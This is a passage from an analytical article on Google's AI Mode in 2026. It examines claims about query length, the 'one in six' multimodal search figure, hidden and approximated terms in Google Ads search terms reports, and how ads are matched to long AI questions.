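The ChatGPT-like tool looked different and gave a different kind of answer, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. People may write more because doing so gets them better answers, which is close to Google's argument that better AI lets people say what they mean. But if they write more because the box looks like a place for conversation, a redesign could lengthen queries without improving the answers, and Google has since redesigned the box.

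### The search box of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, the day it released its report on AI Mode, Google began rolling out a new search box in every country and language where AI Mode was available. Google's *A new era for AI Search* presents it as the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. The box grows as a person types and accepts text, images, files, videos and open browser tabs. It also offers AI-written suggestions that go "beyond autocomplete" to help people formulate a question. 9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* describes shortcuts below the box to AI Mode and live voice search. The same day, Google let people worldwide ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode.

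According to SiliconANGLE's *Google reimagines search with AI agents and generative interfaces* (2026), Google changed the search box because people were asking longer questions and the constrained box was getting in their way. If so, the old box had been keeping queries short, which explains some of the gap in query length between AI Mode and traditional search. It's less clear that more room will lengthen queries by itself. Belkin's group found that it did, but in the laptop study, people who saw the big bar wrote full sentences no more often than those who saw the small one.

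The suggestions may matter more. Ordinary autocomplete would finish "workout wi" as a short phrase, but the new box could offer a 12-word question about avoiding cardio. If Google logs accepted suggestions as queries, words its model wrote will raise the average query length.

The new box can also make Google's ratio misleading. If traditional queries grow from 4 words to 5 and AI Mode queries from 12 to 12.5, people are writing longer queries in both, but the ratio drops from 3 to 2.5. An advertiser also can't tell from a steady ratio whether queries have grown, because both averages could have doubled.

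The two products are also becoming harder to tell apart. TechRadar reports that the search box selects "on the fly" what kind of AI might help with a query, and that the demonstration video didn't show the AI Mode icon. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, argues that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are becoming one product. If the search box starts sending long queries to AI Mode and short ones to a page of links, the ratio between their lengths will mostly reflect how Google sorts queries.

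Outsiders can't easily find a group of people unaffected by these changes. Engadget's *Google shoves more AI into Search, including a dynamic Search box* reported no word on whether people would be able to turn the new features off. Google published its May figures on the day the new box began to roll out, so they cover searches made before then. Pichai's October comparison may be the first to include searches made with the new box.

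### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest useful data would be the average length of all Google queries in the same month of several years, along with AI Mode's share of queries and their average length. Suppose the overall average rose from four words to five while AI Mode went from nothing to 7% of searches, with an average of 12 words each. The shift to AI Mode would account for 0.56 of the extra word. The other 0.44 would have to come from traditional queries, which would now average about 4.5 words. That increase would be the best sign that people's writing had changed outside AI Mode, provided that Google counted typed words separately from accepted suggestions.

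It would be better still to follow the same people over time, because new users keep changing the average. Researchers could compare each person's queries in the ordinary box before and after they took up AI Mode, with people who never used it as a control. They could also repeat the experiment that Xu and colleagues ran, using AI Mode and the old search box. The explanations predict different results:

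| Explanation | A person's queries in the old box after taking up AI Mode | Same task, with AI Mode or the old box assigned at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People have dropped the keyword habit | Longer | Little difference |
| People save harder questions for AI Mode | The same or shorter | Little difference |
| Google steers long queries towards AI answers | The same or shorter | Little difference |
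| The interface draws out longer text | About the same | Longer in AI Mode |

Neither test can distinguish harder questions from Google's steering. To tell them apart, Google would have to break down its AI Mode average by how each query got there. If steering is the cause, queries from people who opened AI Mode themselves should be about as long as traditional search queries, and the extra length should come from people who arrived through an AI Overview or were sent there by the search box.

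More than one explanation is likely to be true, so the size of each effect matters more than which explanation is best. Google could measure the interface's effect by randomly assigning users to the old or new search box and to links or a written answer, in all four combinations. The box would be responsible if people who got only links wrote longer queries in the new box than in the old one. If people using the old box wrote longer queries when they got written answers, they would be doing so because the answers made the effort worthwhile.

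## Multimodal searches and the "one in six" figure

Mohan's other podcast figure, that one in six searches is multimodal, measures how people enter a query. A mode is a kind of input, such as typing, speech or a picture. Someone who says "workout without cardio" wants the same thing as someone who types it, but Google counts only the spoken query as multimodal.

### What counts as multimodal

Researchers who study how people use computers generally call input multimodal when it combines two or more modes, as when someone points at a place on a map and asks aloud how to get there. PPC Land similarly defined multimodal search in 2025 as integrating several input methods in one search interface.

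Google's definition is looser. In its May report on AI Mode, Google defined "multimodal" in brackets as "non-text" and listed voice, images, video and Search Live, which lets people hold a spoken conversation with Search. A query counts if it uses any one of these. "Non-text" is slightly inaccurate, because people can upload a photograph and type a question about it.

The two definitions disagree on several everyday cases:

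| What the person does | Multimodal in Google's sense? | Combines two kinds of input? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types "workout without cardio" | No | No |
| Says the same words aloud | Yes | No |
| Photographs a dumbbell and adds nothing | Yes | No |
| Photographs a dumbbell and types "how heavy is this?" | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Circles a dumbbell in a video on a phone screen | Probably | Only if the gesture counts separately from the image |
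| Types "design a logo for my gym" | No | No |

Dictated queries are hard to classify because software turns the speech into text, so Google may search for exactly the same words that someone else typed. Google can count a query as voice only if it knows that the person spoke. If they used the microphone on their phone's keyboard, the search box receives ordinary text, and Google would probably log the query as typed.

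Circle to Search is an Android feature that lets people search for something on their screen by holding down the home button or navigation bar, then circling or tapping the item. In a July 2025 interview that PPC Land reported, Stein mentioned it alongside cameras and screenshots as an example of multimodal searching. Google had connected the feature to AI Mode earlier that month, so a circled dumbbell might count as an AI Mode search or only as an ordinary visual search, depending on where the person got the answer. Google (2025) had also used "multi-modal Search" for AI Overviews combined with either Circle to Search or Lens, Google's tool for searching with a camera or a picture. Those searches start with a picture and return a written summary, which makes them different from both AI Mode searches and ordinary visual searches.

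The logo request is a text query even though the answer is a picture. Google reported in May that requests for AI Mode to create images had more than tripled since the start of the year, but typed requests like this don't count toward the multimodal share. Editing requests are more likely to include an image, since "photo" tops Google's list of things people ask AI Mode to edit, and people normally upload the photo they want edited. Some of the growth in image input may therefore come from people retouching pictures, which an advertiser wouldn't consider searching.

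Spoken conversations also make Google's figure hard to interpret, because it is a share of queries and not of people. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, listed Search Live among the multimodal features that Google had recently released worldwide. Suppose 50 people each type one query, and one person speaks ten times in a single conversation. If Google counts each turn as a query, ten of the 60 queries, or one in six, are spoken, but only one of the 51 people spoke.

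### How the claim changed during 2026

Google has given at least five versions of the multimodal figure, two of them on the same day in May and two on the same day in October.

| Date | Who said it | Wording | Searches covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 February | Google, on its earnings call | "Nearly one in six AI Mode queries" | AI Mode, no country given |
| 19 May | Google, in its report | "More than one in six AI Mode searches" | AI Mode in the United States |
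| 19 May | Mohan, announcing the report | "More than one in six searches in the U.S." | All US searches, if read literally |
| 28 October | Mohan, in Rijo | "one in every six searches" | Not stated |
| 28 October | Pichai, in Kanchwala | one in five, counting documents | AI Mode, no country given |

The fraction barely changes until the last row, but the set of searches it refers to changes a great deal. Similarweb estimates that AI Mode handles 6.8% of searches, so one in six AI Mode searches would be about 1.1% of all Google searches, or one in 88. If the fraction applies to all Google searches, it covers nearly 15 times as many.

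Mohan's May post looks broader in the table than it does in context. The sentence comes from a list she introduced as insights about AI Mode in the United States, so "searches" could mean AI Mode searches. The source note in her version for business customers is inconclusive because it names no product, though it also covers the query-length figure, which is definitely about AI Mode.

The rest of Mohan's sentence gives a better clue, since she added that image searches were growing by over 40% a month. In the report, Google gave that growth rate for searches with image input in AI Mode, and it can't be right for Google as a whole. Stein said in July 2025 that visual searching on Google had grown 65% in a year, which is only about 4% a month. At 40% a month, 25 billion monthly visual searches would grow to more than 500 billion in nine months, exceeding Google's total of about 417 billion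 searches a month (5 trillion a year). The growth rate must therefore refer to AI Mode, and the one-in-six figure in the same sentence very likely does too.

Many readers would have seen only the broad wording. Talk Android's *One Year of AI Mode* reported that more than one in six "US searches" used voice or images. It also put "More Voice Search" in the headline and said voice and image inputs were both growing fast, although Google had given a growth rate only for images.

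By October, Mohan had dropped the product, the country and the words "more than". Pichai's figure of one in five, from the same day, doesn't necessarily contradict her one in six. The difference is one in 30, so both could be right for AI Mode if about 3% of its queries included a document but no voice or image. This is plausible because the search box that Google introduced in May accepts files. But counting documents stretches the idea of a non-text search, since an uploaded PDF may contain only text.

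Google also dropped a qualifier from a claim about Circle to Search. In its article for marketers from about May 2025, Google wrote that younger users who try the feature start 10% of their searches with it. *How AI Search is reshaping the growth playbook for CMOs*, a Google article for Indian advertisers published after May 2026, says the feature accounts for more than 10% of queries "for younger consumers", whether or not they have tried it. If 30% of younger people had tried it and everyone searched equally often, 10% of those users' searches would be 3% of all younger people's searches. Use may have spread between the two articles. The feature was available on over 250 million Android devices at the time of the first article and over 580 million by February 2026, though these counts don't show how many people use it.

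### Could one in six apply to all of Google?

Google hasn't published a multimodal share that clearly covers all its searches, but its other figures allow a rough check. Google put its total at more than 5 trillion searches a year, based on internal data from January 2025. One in six of those would be about 833 billion, so visual, voice and other non-text searches would have to add up to about that many for the figure to apply to all Google searches.

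Google has given several figures for visual searches. Reid put Lens at nearly 20 billion a month, and Google's article from about May 2025 gave more than 100 billion for the year so far, which is also about 20 billion a month. Google later raised the monthly figure to more than 25 billion and repeated it to Indian advertisers in 2026. In October, according to Kanchwala, Pichai said Google was handling more than 50 billion a month.

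Pichai's figure may cover more than Lens, such as pictures people upload to AI Mode. But ordinary growth could account for most of the increase. If visual searches averaged 20 billion a month in early 2025 and kept growing by 65% a year, they would have reached about 44 billion by October 2026. The 25 billion figure was probably out of date by the time Google gave it to Indian advertisers.

The choice between the two figures makes a big difference to the check:

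| Visual searches a month | Visual searches a year | Share of 5 trillion | Needed from voice and other inputs to reach one in six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 billion | 300 billion | 6% | 533 billion, or 10.7% |
| 50 billion | 600 billion | 12% | 233 billion, or 4.7% |

The broad claim looks much more plausible with the newer figure, because voice and other inputs would need to supply less than half as many searches as pictures do. With the older figure, they would have to supply nearly twice as many as pictures.

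The total is also out of date because queries have grown since January 2025, and a higher total makes the broad claim somewhat harder to meet. Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* that Pichai gave neither a growth rate nor a total in October. If the total has risen to 6 trillion, for example, one in six is a trillion, and 600 billion visual searches leave 400 billion for the other inputs, or 6.7% of all searches.

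Several other problems limit the check:

- The volumes are worldwide, while Google's May figures are for the United States.
- A spoken question about a photograph could count as both a voice search and a visual search. Adding separate totals would count it twice.
- Google may not include every Lens or Circle to Search request in its 5 trillion. If it leaves some out, dividing one number by the other overstates the visual share.

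On the same figures, most visual searching probably happens outside AI Mode. At a 6.8% share of 5 trillion searches, AI Mode would handle about 340 billion a year. One in five of those is 68 billion, including voice and document searches. Even if all of them involved pictures, they would be only about a ninth of the 600 billion visual searches a year that Pichai's monthly figure implies. A shop that wants people to find its products from photographs therefore has more to gain from Lens and Circle to Search than from AI Mode. Google says that one in five Lens searches shows commercial intent (a sign that the person may want to buy something), which at 25 billion searches a month is 5 billion.

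### Voice search before AI Mode

People were searching by voice long before AI Mode existed. In May 2016, Pichai told Google's developer conference that voice made up 20% of queries in Google's mobile app and on Android devices in the United States. That share is higher than the one in six that Google now gives for voice, images and video together, but the two figures cover different sets of searches. The 2016 figure excluded desktop computers, where people seldom speak to a search engine.

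If voice made up a fifth of those mobile queries a decade ago, it could well make up 5% to 7% of all Google searches now, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out the broad reading of "one in six". The wording is better evidence against that reading, because every version that names a product names AI Mode.

In 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted that at least half of all searches would use speech or images within five years. Even on the broad reading, one in six in 2026 would be only a third of the minimum he predicted.

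Voice search is also relevant to the claim about longer queries. In *Searching by Talking*, published in 2016, Ido Guy compared about half a million spoken queries from Yahoo's mobile search app with typed ones. The spoken queries averaged 4.2 words, compared with 3.2 for the typed ones, and were closer to natural language. Guy also found that people used voice more for some subjects than others, so the extra word may partly reflect the subject of the search.

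A gap of that size explains very little of the tripling Google reports. If 14% of AI Mode queries were spoken and each was about 30% longer than a typed one, speech would raise the average length by about 4%. Spoken queries in AI Mode may be longer than those Yahoo recorded in the 2010s, but at a 14% share they would have to be about eight times as long as typed queries to double the average by themselves.

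### Image growth and the nearly steady total

In the May report, Google wrote that searches with image input had grown by more than 40% a month since AI Mode's launch, while all AI Mode queries had more than doubled each quarter. Doubling each quarter is growth of about 26% a month. If both figures are taken at their minimum, the share of AI Mode queries with an image grows by about 11% a month (1.40 / 1.26 = 1.11), so a share of 5% would become about 5.6%. At that rate, the share would reach 3.5 times its starting level in a year.

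The total multimodal share rose far less, from just under one in six in February to just over one in six in May. The figures are consistent if images were initially a small part of the total. The table below starts with images at either 2% or 8% of AI Mode queries in February and assumes that share grows by 11% a month. It treats "nearly one in six" as 16.3%, "more than one in six" as 17%, and Pichai's one in five as 20%.

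| | February | May | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All multimodal queries | 16.3% | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| Images, if they began at 2% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Voice and other inputs | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Images, if they began at 8% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 18.6% |
| Voice and other inputs | 8.3% | 6.0% | 1.4% |

If images started at 2%, the figures are consistent: voice holds a steady share, images push the total past one in six, and documents could account for the small increase in other inputs by October. If images started at 8%, they would leave only 1.4% for voice and documents combined, which is hard to believe after Google had promoted spoken conversations and added file uploads. So either images were still a small part of AI Mode in early 2026, or their share has been growing more slowly than 11% a month.

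Slower growth is quite possible, since Google's 40% covers the whole period since launch. If image queries grew by 60% a month for the first six months and 22.5% a month for the next six, they would reach the same level as with 40% growth every month. But in the second six months they would grow more slowly than AI Mode as a whole, so their share would fall. Google's other growth figure is also a minimum. If AI Mode queries multiplied by 2.5 each quarter instead of doubling, the image share would rise by only about 3% a month. Google gave no growth rates for the months after May, so the October column depends on the earlier rates having continued.

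The split between spoken and visual queries matters to advertisers. A spoken request for adjustable dumbbells contains words that a dumbbell maker could have chosen as keywords. A photograph of a dumbbell may contain no words, so Google has to work out what the person wants from the picture before it can match an ad.

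## The search terms advertisers see and the queries people enter

A search term is the text that Google Ads reports as the search that triggered an ad, and it can differ from the query a person entered. For example, if someone searches with a photograph of a dumbbell and sees a dumbbell maker's ad, the maker's Google Ads account may list the search term as "adjustable dumbbells", even though the query was a photograph with no words.

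Advertisers find these terms in the search terms report, which lists each one with its impressions (how often the ad appeared), clicks and conversions. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other result the advertiser chooses to count. A dumbbell maker might find that it is paying for clicks from "free workout plan" and add "free" as a negative keyword, a word or phrase that blocks its ads from matching searches. Companies in regulated industries also check the terms for compliance problems, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Alters Search Terms Reporting For AI Queries In Google Ads*.

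For an ordinary typed search, the term in Google's search terms report is usually what the person entered, apart from small changes such as corrected spelling. But the report leaves out rare terms, and for some AI searches it shows Google's approximation of what the person wanted. Both practices can make queries look shorter than they are.

### Rare searches are missing from the report

In September 2020, Google began showing advertisers only the terms that "a significant number of users" had searched for, even if a rarer term had led to a click on their ad. Within days, Turbett, Edrington and Konowal (2020) measured the effect for the marketing agency Seer Interactive. They found that the change hid the search terms behind 28% of paid search budgets (*Google Ads Removes Search Terms for 28% of Paid Search Budgets*). PPC Land cites research shared on LinkedIn that put the hidden share of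 search term data at between 27% and 73% as of 2025.

Ginny Marvin, the Google liaison who hosts the podcast, said in July 2025 that Google lists a term if enough people search for it across all of Google, regardless of how often it triggers one advertiser's ads. She didn't say how many people are enough.

Advertisers still pay for clicks from searches with missing terms. According to Google's developer documentation, these clicks count in a campaign's total but not in its search term reports, so an advertiser can estimate the hidden part by subtraction. If a campaign had 1,000 clicks and the report accounts for 640, the other 360, or 36%, have no visible term. For campaigns that use AI Max, a setting that matches ads to searches beyond the advertiser's own keywords, Google provides a second report that overlaps with the first. Adding the two together counts some clicks twice, which makes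 the hidden part look too small.

Long queries are more likely to be rare, because each extra word gives people another chance to phrase things differently. Thousands of people may type "adjustable dumbbells", but far fewer will ask which set suits a small flat and a bad wrist, and few of them will word the question the same way.

Suppose 1,000 people type "adjustable dumbbells", 1,000 others each ask a different 12-word question, and the dumbbell maker's ad appears every time. The average query has seven words. If Google leaves out the questions because each is unique, the report contains only "adjustable dumbbells", and the average search term has two words.

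The same report can also hide a change over time. If all 2,000 people had typed "adjustable dumbbells" a year earlier, the true average query length has risen from two words to seven, while the reported average has stayed at two. The only sign of the change is that the report now covers 1,000 impressions, while the campaign total is still 2,000.

The average also depends on how an analyst calculates it. If Google withheld nothing, the report would list 1,001 different terms, nearly all of them 12 words long. Counting each term once gives an average of almost 12 words, but weighting each term by its impressions gives seven, which is the actual average length of a search.

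Some long queries are common, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Google's AI-written suggestions could make more long queries common by offering thousands of people the same wording.

### What the hidden clicks cost

Collin Slattery, the founder of Taikun Digital, studied what advertisers get for clicks whose search terms they can't see. His July 2025 study covered 933 campaigns with nearly 14 million clicks and more than $20 million in spending. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads hidden search terms cost advertisers* reported that clicks on hidden terms cost 52% more than clicks on visible ones, and that people who saw ads on hidden terms clicked 44% less often. Slattery put the loss at 85 cents for every dollar of advertising.

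Part of such a gap could come from a difference in the mix of searches. Searches for a company's own name tend to be common, which makes them more likely to be visible, and their clicks tend to be cheap. Suppose a brand click costs $1 and any other click costs $3, whether or not Google shows the term. If half of the visible clicks are brand clicks, the average visible click costs $2. If only a tenth of the hidden clicks are brand clicks, the average hidden click costs $2.80, or 40% more.

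Slattery's breakdown partly supports this explanation. Outside brand searches, he found little difference between visible and hidden traffic. But hidden brand searches did much worse than visible ones, and a different mix of brand and other searches can't explain that gap. Perhaps common brand searches come mostly from people who want to buy, while rare ones include customers asking about a late delivery. The 85-cent figure also depends on what the money would otherwise have earned, and the advertiser might not have been able to buy more of the cheaper clicks.

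Marvin replied that Google had raised the threshold for reporting terms purely to protect privacy. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Defends Hidden Search Terms As Solely Privacy Driven* (2025) contains her full response. She said the threshold applies to all queries, and that Google matches ads to queries it predicts will help reach the advertiser's target return, whether or not those queries will appear in the report. She also pointed to the small difference outside brand searches and said Google could look more closely at the brand result.

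Slattery wasn't persuaded. He wrote that the practice was about "monetizing low-quality inventory" and that the difference in returns between hidden and visible terms was too large to be explained by volume alone.

His data can't show Google's motive, because a threshold meant to protect privacy would hide the same rare queries as one meant to conceal poor clicks. The privacy argument is most convincing for long AI queries, where people may mention an injury, a budget and the town they live in. It is a weaker reason for withholding totals, because Google could keep the wording secret and still publish how many hidden queries had two, five or twelve words.

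Those totals would also test another of Slattery's remarks, that hidden queries are similar to visible ones in structure, including word count. If he's right, leaving them out wouldn't lower the average length. But Google doesn't give advertisers the text of hidden queries, so he couldn't have counted their words directly. His study also came out just weeks after AI Mode opened to all Americans, so it offers little evidence about the long questions people ask there now.

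### Google's "best approximation"

In May 2026, advertisers noticed that a Google Ads help page had a new passage about searches that involve Lens, AI Mode, AI Overviews or autocomplete. Google wrote that for some of these searches, the reported search term is "the best approximation of the user's intent".

Anthony Higman, who runs the advertising firm Adsquire, first drew attention to the added text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Search Terms Report Shows Best Approximation Of User's Intent* (2026) followed on 13 May and said only that Google had added the text "at some point". Archived copies of the page confirm that older versions lacked the text but don't show when Google added it. Several practitioners said on LinkedIn that Google had already been doing what the text describes for a while, so the practice probably began before May 2026.

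The passage also says that keywords may not get their usual priority in these searches, and that Google instead selects ads by inferred intent. For the report, the consequence is that a term can differ from the query in both wording and length. Google hasn't explained how much it changes, so the terms below are invented:

| What the person enters | Words entered | A term Google might report | Words reported |
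| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A photograph of a dumbbell | 0 | "adjustable dumbbells" | 2 |
| "I hate cardio. Give me a routine that avoids it but still works." | 13 | "workout without cardio" | 3 |
| The follow-up "make it twenty minutes a day" | 6 | "20 minute workout" | 3 |

Google has good reasons to show advertisers an approximation of some queries. A photograph has to be turned into text to appear in a list of terms, and a follow-up question is useless to an advertiser who can't see the question before it. Search Engine Journal suggests that Google may also want to avoid exposing raw conversations. However, Google's developer documentation for AI Max defines a search term as "The query the user entered", which can't be literally true when the user entered a photograph.

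Some advertisers have gone further than the help text. Chris Chambers, who heads paid search at the agency Understory, wrote that the term shown for a click through AI Max or an AI Overview might be "a different query entirely". The help text covers AI Overviews but doesn't mention AI Max. An ordinary typed search that AI Max matches to an ad may still appear word for word.

Alex Lin, a Google Ads manager, said in a comment quoted by PPC Land that Google was already reducing long queries to a "synthetic keyword", often of no more than three words. This is one practitioner's impression, and it is hard to check without knowing what people originally entered. If he is right, Google might report all 1,000 long questions in the dumbbell example as "adjustable dumbbell set". That term would be common enough to appear in the report, assuming that Google applies its volume threshold to the synthetic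 keyword and not to the original question.

| | Searches included | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries people entered | 2,000 | 7 |
| Report that leaves out the rare questions | 1,000 | 2 |
| Report that lists each question as "adjustable dumbbell set" | 2,000 | 2.5 |

In the last row, every search has a visible term, so the advertiser can't detect the long questions by looking for missing impressions. The report appears complete, but the query length it implies is off by more than four words.

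Approximation also makes negative keywords less dependable. The dumbbell maker might block "free workout plan", and Google might then report the next person's similar question as "home exercise routine". Chambers expects this to hurt large online shops less than companies that sell through enquiries, which get fewer conversions for Google's automated bidding to learn from and rely more on blocking bad searches by hand. Google hasn't said whether it checks negative keywords against the original query, the approximation or both, so it isn't clear how serious the problem is.

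A label on approximated terms would help, and at least one consultant has publicly asked for one. In October 2026 Google added four columns to the report for AI Max campaigns. According to *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns for AI Max* (Rijo, 2026), they show the source of the match, landing page, headline and description, so advertisers can tell their own choices from Google's automation. None of the columns shows where the wording of the search term came from.

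### An analysis that found longer search terms

Two analyses have looked for longer queries in advertisers' records, and they disagree. In Search Engine Land's *Google Ads data shows query length shift post-AI Mode*, the marketing executive Jason Tabeling found a large shift away from searches of one or two words.

Tabeling writes that his data run from January 2025 "through August 2026", but the article was already online on 8 July 2026, so he most likely meant August 2025. That date also fits his description of the article as an update to work he did a year earlier. The earlier work is apparently Search Engine Land's *How search query length is shifting in the LLM era*, which covered 41 million search terms over 29 months ending in May 2024. That analysis had also found search terms getting longer since the launch of ChatGPT, but slowly.

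The table gives the share of ad impressions and conversions from search terms of each length. Tabeling doesn't state the figures marked with an asterisk, but they follow from the others because the shares add up to 100%.

| Length of search term | Impressions, January | Impressions, August | Conversions, start | Conversions, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 words | 42% | 24% | 76%* | 41%* |
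| 3–4 words | 33% | 48% | 20% | 46% |
| 5 words or more | 25%* | 28%* | 4% | 13% |

The conversion figures contain a second error or an unexplained change of measure. In one paragraph, Tabeling writes that terms of one or two words fell from 62% of conversions to 52% in a year. In the next, he gives a fall of 35 percentage points, which matches the other rows of the table. The smaller fall may come from a chart with different start and end dates. The share of short terms drops in both versions, but one drop is three and a half times the other, so neither figure is safe to quote alone.

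The impressions are more useful for judging length. Most of the shift was from one or two words to three or four, as if people had gone from "dumbbells" to "adjustable dumbbells for women". Terms of five words or more gained only three percentage points. If the three groups averaged 1.5, 3.5 and 6 words, the overall average rose from about 3.3 words to 3.7 in eight months, a noticeable increase of 13% but far from tripling.

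AI Mode can't have caused much of the increase. Semrush recorded a share of roughly 1% for AI Mode in mid-2025. At that share, queries three times as long would have raised the average length by only 2%, even if all of them were reported word for word.

Advertisers can get longer search terms without any change in how people search, though people may also have been typing longer queries into the ordinary search box. Google announced AI Max in May 2025, in the middle of the period Tabeling covered. A dumbbell maker that used to advertise only on "dumbbells" could switch it on and start appearing for "adjustable dumbbells for small flats", a search that people had been making all along. Search terms could also have become longer because the clients in the data changed, and Tabeling doesn't say how many accounts he used or whether they stayed the same.

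Google's approximations are another possible explanation. Lin believes Google was already reporting long questions as terms of about three words. If so, those questions would have added to the three-to-four-word group, where nearly all the growth occurred, and queries would have lengthened more than Tabeling measured.

### The study of 400 accounts

Rémi Kerhoas published results from more than 400 Google Ads accounts on 9 November 2026, twelve days after the podcast. He found no clear shift toward longer queries in the search terms report, which he took as a sign of gaps in the report. In his title, he calls AI search activity "nearly invisible" there.

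That reading is plausible given what Google withholds and approximates, but the average would also be flat if people hadn't changed how they search. Even if Google reported everything, the average could look nearly flat, because at Similarweb's estimate of AI Mode's share, its longer queries would add only about half a word. Changes in season, budget and settings could easily hide an increase that small. Using 400 accounts reduces the influence of any one advertiser, but it doesn't fix gaps that affect every account.

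The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Tabeling's data probably end more than a year before Kerhoas published, and the accounts may have had quite different keywords and settings. Neither result tests Mohan's comparison between AI Mode and traditional queries, since Tabeling and Kerhoas looked for a trend in reported terms as a whole. Google's ratio could be right even if that trend is flat, and something other than AI Mode could explain a steep one.

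### Long searches without ads

A search can appear in an advertiser's report only if the advertiser's ad appeared, and that may not happen on many AI searches. In November 2025 Adthena, a company that monitors search advertising, found ads in AI Overviews on 0.052% of 25,000 searches, or about 13. Google has since added ads to more of its AI products, but they don't necessarily appear on long queries. Rijo (2026), in *Adthena*, reported that by September 2026 searches of one or two words accounted for most ad views in AI Overviews, the reverse of what Adthena had found in April. People's search habits are unlikely to have reversed in five months. A change in where Google places ads is a more plausible explanation, and it would make the searches in advertisers' reports shorter even if people were writing longer ones.

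AI Mode has had a similar restriction. *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode* (Adegbola, 2026) reported in September that Google was testing ads there from exact and phrase match keywords, the settings that keep ads closest to an advertiser's chosen words. The test covers people who show clear, direct intent. Before the test, an advertiser who used only those settings may have had no ads in AI Mode, and therefore no AI Mode searches in its report.

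Website owners can see queries in Search Console, and in the last week of the GSC Wizard study, 88 of 118 sites had at least one that looked like part of a conversation with an AI. On the typical site, these queries' share of impressions had risen sevenfold over the 16 months of data. These searches clearly exist, and Google records some with their wording intact. We can't tell from the contrast with Kerhoas's result whether advertisers miss them because Google hides the terms or because no ad appeared, since a site can turn up in unpaid results on a page with no ads.

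Advertisers disagree about whether they are getting less search query data. *39% Of Advertisers Are Losing Search Query Data* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a survey of 350 advertisers by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, in which 39% said they were getting less and 45% said they were getting more. Both groups could be right, because Google has added search term data to some automated campaigns that used to lack it. An advertiser who relies on those campaigns could have gained a report while another lost terms from an old one. An advertiser might also count extra columns as more data, even if a growing part of its spending has no visible search term.

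Jarboe recommends that advertisers check how much of their Google Ads spending they can tie to a search term. Tracking that share each month is more reliable than going by a general impression. If the share falls, people may be entering more long, rare queries, though a higher reporting threshold or a broader choice of keywords would also lower it. A steady share is harder to interpret, because Google may be turning long questions into short, common terms, which would keep the share from falling.

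## How Google matches ads to long questions

A search can appear in an advertiser's report only if Google has decided that the advertiser's ad fits it. Google argues that keywords work poorly for this when people ask long questions, and that it should instead use AI to determine what the person wants.

### Exact, phrase and broad match

An advertiser gives each keyword a match type, which sets how far a search can depart from it. For the keyword "adjustable dumbbells", the three types work like this:

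- Exact match covers searches with the same meaning, such as "dumbbells with adjustable weight".
- Phrase match covers searches that include the keyword's meaning, such as "adjustable dumbbells for a small flat".
- Broad match covers related searches even if they don't include that meaning, such as "home strength equipment".

Google decides what counts as the same meaning, and its definition has become broader. PPC Land (2026) reports an analysis by Mike Ryan of the advertising firm Smarter Ecommerce, covering 383 million ad impressions for online shops in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In the first half of 2025, nearly all impressions from exact match keywords were actually exact, but by July 2026 only about 71% were. In one documented case, an exact match keyword built around "hypoallergenic" triggered ads on 13 queries that didn't include that idea.

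Literal matching would be impractical for long questions. If each word in a query had one alternative that kept the meaning the same, a three-word query would have eight possible wordings, a 12-word question would have 4,096, and a 25-word question would have more than 33 million. Real sentences aren't that flexible at every word, but a long question still has too many possible wordings for anyone to list by hand.

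Matching by meaning solves much of the problem of varied wording, because Google can treat different wordings of the same question as one. But long questions also add conditions. "Which adjustable dumbbells suit a small flat and a bad wrist?" is more specific than the keyword "adjustable dumbbells", so it shouldn't be an exact match. It can be a phrase match, since it includes the keyword's meaning. A question that never mentions equipment is neither an exact match nor a phrase match for that keyword.

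When several of an advertiser's keywords could fit an ordinary search, Google chooses among them in a set order, according to PPC Land. An exact match keyword identical to the search term comes first, followed by an identical phrase or broad match keyword. If no keyword is identical, Google's AI compares the meaning of the search with the keywords and web pages in each ad group, a set of related ads within a campaign. Google breaks ties using Ad Rank, the score it uses in its ad auctions. Google may not follow this order for AI searches, because it doesn't consider them technically identical to any keyword.

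### Matching to the answer

At the end of the October podcast, Marvin said that Google matches ads in AI search to "both the query and the content of the AI response", as Rijo reports. According to PPC Land (2026), Chris Monkman, Google's senior director for ads in AI experiences, had described the same method in May, saying that Google's AI model, Gemini, uses both the query and the full AI Mode response to determine which ads are relevant.

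*About ads and AI Overviews*, a Google help page for advertisers, gives the clearest example. Someone asks "why is my pool green and how do I clean it", which doesn't mention a product. The AI Overview suggests testing the water and vacuuming the pool. Google infers from both the question and the answer that the person might buy something, and it can show ads for "pool vacuum cleaners". An ad inside the AI Overview has to win the auction and be relevant to both the question and the AI Overview. Google ranks ads above or below the AI Overview with its existing system, so one results page can contain ads chosen in two ways.

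An advertiser's chances therefore depend partly on the answer the AI generates after someone asks a question. If the AI recommends resistance bands to a person who hates cardio, a dumbbell maker's ad will probably be a weaker match than if the AI had recommended weights. The dumbbell maker can't see that answer or bid on its wording.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose someone enters this 25-word question in AI Mode: "I hate cardio and live in a small flat. How can I get fit at home in twenty minutes a day with a bad wrist?" The searches, answer and ad in the table are invented, because Google hasn't published a full record of a real case.

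| Step | What might happen | Documented or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query fan-out | The model writes short searches, such as "20 minute strength workout" and "compact home gym equipment" | Google has described the technique; the length and wording of the searches are inferred |
| Written answer | The model suggests a strength routine and a pair of adjustable dumbbells | Google has documented that the model builds its answer from the searches |
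| Inferred intent | Google judges that the person might buy dumbbells | Documented in general terms; the signals and their weights are unknown |
| Choice of an ad | A maker with "adjustable dumbbells" on broad match wins the auction | Google documents the auction and the relevance test for AI Overviews; that AI Mode uses the same test is inferred |
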